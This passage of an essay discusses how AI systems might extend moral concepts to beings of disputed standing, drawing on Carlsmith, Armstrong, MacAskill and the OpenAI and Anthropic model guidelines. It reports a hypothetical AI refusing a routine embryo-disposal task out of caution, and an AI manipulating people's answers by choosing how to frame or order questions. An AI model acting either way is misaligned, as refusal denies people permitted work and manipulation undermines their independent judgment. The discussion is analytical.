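The builders also have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky proposed starting with the humans alive at the time. Pigs would then be protected only if the idealised humans cared about them, as they might well do. A builder who included the pigs' own wishes from the start would already have taken a position on whether pigs count. The procedure therefore can't settle who has moral standing without first assuming part of the answer.

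Yudkowsky later described the plan as too complicated for the first advanced AI. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith doubts that developers should aim for anything like it. He would rather they built AIs that follow instructions, don't escape human control and help people make better decisions. Such an AI needs to apply its concepts well only in the situations it meets. It also helps if the AI respects a concept such as honesty rather than trying to maximise it, because maximising tends to lead to strange borderline cases.

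### Keeping several extensions

Armstrong's alternative is to generate several extensions of a concept and avoid outcomes that are very bad under any of them. This doesn't require anyone to work out what ideal humans would think. It works best when caution requires little sacrifice. For example, a kitchen robot might use two concepts of harm, one that covers lobsters and one that doesn't. Splitting a lobster quickly is acceptable under both and costs the restaurant almost nothing, so the robot can do that without deciding what a lobster feels.

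The philosophers Sebo and Long defend similar caution towards AI. They argue that humans have a duty to give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will meet this condition by 2030. Their conclusion is less radical than it may sound, because consideration could mean something as modest as checking whether an easy precaution is available.

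Filan objected that two extensions can require opposite things. A fertility clinic might ask an AI to schedule the disposal of embryos that a couple no longer wants. Under one extension this kills several children, and under another it is a routine task. If the AI refuses, the couple must keep paying to store the embryos or find someone else to dispose of them, so its caution burdens people whose standing nobody doubts.

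Applying the method to all 64 rules raises a less obvious difficulty. Each of the six disputed kinds of being has standing under 32 of them. If harming any being with standing counts as very bad, an AI that avoids everything that is very bad under any rule has to treat all six kinds as having standing, which in effect means following the most inclusive rule. To avoid this, it would have to give some rules less weight than others and have reasons for the weights.

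An AI could also ask people what to do. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and lists "safe, conservative actions" as another option when they are unsure. This makes sense for most tasks. But if a robot asks a chef whether to boil a lobster alive, it learns only what that chef wants, which doesn't settle whether the lobster's welfare matters.

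Carlsmith describes three situations in which asking people would fail even if everyone meant well. People may be unable to understand the case, there may be no time to explain it, or the way the AI explains it may determine their answer. His main example of the last is manipulation, since an AI might know that different ways of putting the question would get different answers.

The trolley experiments suggest that this could happen with ordinary questions. An AI discussing two cases has to mention one of them first, and if it had read those studies, it could influence even a philosopher's answer by choosing the order.

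### Extending concepts as people would endorse

If an AI can't always ask, it has to extend some concepts by itself. Carlsmith points out that part of philosophers' work is figuring out how concepts apply to unusual cases, often by seeking reflective equilibrium. He wants AIs to do this in ways humans would endorse on reflection, which he calls human-like philosophy. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

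He says "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no correct answer. His example is whether to use pigs in medical experiments. Different value systems give different answers, and people who share a value system might still extend it differently. We may still want an AI to extend our concepts the way we would. Teaching it moral philosophy would then be more like raising a child in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics.

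Carlsmith separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects the capability to come eventually as AIs improve. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives reasons for optimism, including that philosophers don't need laboratories, so an AI could make progress quickly. It also argues that whatever gives humans philosophical knowledge can probably be copied. But it warns that improved versions of today's models would still leave many questions unsolved.

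Carlsmith worries more about disposition, and the farm experiment illustrates why. Most of the models spared animals only when they were instructed to act morally. More philosophical skill would not have changed this unless the models had also been disposed to use it.

The case for Carlsmith's approach is that developers can start on it now without first agreeing on a moral theory. He suggests collecting examples of people extending a concept well in real decisions, which may be more useful than academic papers. Developers could also find people who are good at judging such reasoning, since it is often easier to recognise a good argument than to produce one. They could let models reflect on their principles in a contained setting and see what conclusions the models reach. Carlsmith would leave the hardest questions until safer AIs can help, except for manipulation, because people will be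 relying on persuasive AIs while they work on those questions.

Carlsmith also points out that most philosophical mistakes aren't catastrophic, and that borderline cases often matter less. For example, someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive. This is less reassuring when the dispute is about whether a being can suffer. Many people are unsure whether crabs can suffer, but if crabs can, that uncertainty doesn't make boiling them alive any less bad.

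The obvious objection is that it's unclear whose philosophy the AI should do. A Jain and a follower of Bentham would teach a veterinary AI different ways to treat a dying dog. Carlsmith accepts this and compares it to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned with, but he doesn't try to answer either question. Human-like philosophy may also include human weaknesses, such as the ethicists' tendency to be swayed by the order of the trolley cases. And a developer can't easily check for improvement because, as Carlsmith says, no experiment in ethics shows who was right.

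### Leaving room to change course

MacAskill would rather make sure that mistakes can be corrected than try to work out now how far moral standing should extend. In a conversation with Wiblin, he argued against aiming for any particular utopia, because we don't know enough about what the best future would be. If we locked in today's best guesses, we would also lock in errors that we can't yet see.

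The danger is value lock-in, when one set of values becomes very hard to change. Until now, values could change because rulers died, empires fell and children disagreed with their parents. But an AI that enforced a government's values would not grow old, and its owners could copy it exactly. In its 2025 essays, Forethought gives this as a reason to think that events in the next few decades could have unusually lasting effects. If the slaveholders of 1750 had had such systems, the unlikely quarrel that helped start the British antislavery campaign might have changed nothing.

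*Convergence and Compromise*, from the same series, argues that we shouldn't count on most people reaching the right moral view and being motivated to act on it, even with advanced AI to help them. It argues that compromise between people who continue to disagree is more promising. For example, people who believe that crabs suffer could pay restaurants to stun crabs before cooking them, and a restaurant that cared only about profit would accept. This would benefit both sides, and also the crabs if they can feel.

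But compromise protects a being whose moral standing is disputed only if someone with something to offer cares about it. Enslaved Africans had little to offer the British Parliament, and the compensation that planters bargained for went entirely to slave owners. Forethought also worries about threats, since someone who knows that others care about suffering could demand payment not to cause it.

Keeping moral questions open seems wise, but it can let harm continue in the meantime. People go on slaughtering animals while they deliberate about them. Few of us would want to keep the question of slavery open, and we would be glad if slavery became very hard to bring back. So someone has to decide which questions are settled. Someone also has to stop others from settling the rest by force, and anyone strong enough to do that might be strong enough to impose their own values.

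### What developers have written down

Developers already decide which moral questions to treat as settled when they write principles for their models. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to give context on moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance, but to state clearly that slavery is wrong if someone asks whether it should be legal. Most people today would draw the line in much the same place. A developer following the same policy in 1750 would probably have told its models to present both sides on slavery.

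In one of the document's examples, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The recommended answer says that adoption can save a life, then lists the advantages of each option. OpenAI rejects an answer that favours adoption and mentions puppy mills, because its moralistic tone might alienate people with valid reasons for using a breeder. Under this policy, the user's moral views influence what happens to the dog more than the model's do.

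OpenAI says it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. It also says that greater intelligence alone doesn't settle how to weigh competing values. It therefore prefers explicit rules that people can read, criticise and change. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in August 2026, changing the guidance on teenagers, false premises and models' own abilities, and making some smaller edits.

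Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its earlier constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles, but the version it announced in January 2026 explains the reasons behind its principles. Anthropic thinks a model needs to understand these reasons to apply broad principles in new situations. It keeps fixed rules for a few especially dangerous actions, such as helping with biological weapons. It wants Claude to handle moral uncertainty and disagreement with nuance, which is close to what Carlsmith recommends.

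Anthropic also says it is uncertain whether Claude has, or might one day have, some kind of consciousness or moral status, and that it cares about Claude's wellbeing partly for Claude's own sake. Sebo and Long would presumably welcome this, but Anthropic earns money from Claude's work, and interests of this kind have often distorted people's judgment of animals. OpenAI's document describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" but leaves open whether an AI could have experiences.

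The two approaches are likely to fail in different ways. A model that mostly follows instructions will tend to treat beings whose moral standing is disputed as its customers do, so it is unlikely to surprise anyone but may preserve today's customs. A model that reasons from principles could notice a wrong that its customers overlook. It could also apply a principle in a way nobody intended, and that mistake might be harder to trace than one caused by a badly written rule.

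Both companies want people to be able to correct their models. Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight above its other ethical values for now, because a model's values may be flawed without anyone realising it. Oversight makes it less likely that a mistaken AI will lock in its errors, but it doesn't protect a being that the people in charge have wrongly denied moral standing, since they would see no reason to correct anything.

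Developers could at least make unintended changes easier to see. OpenAI has published a set of tests that check its models against the Model Spec. A company could run similar tests about beings whose moral standing is disputed. It could ask every new model the same questions about crabs, embryos, rivers and other AIs, give it practical tasks that affect them, and publish the results alongside those of earlier models. If training a chatbot to be modest about its own mind had also led it to play down animals' minds, people outside the company could find out before the next model was trained on its answers.
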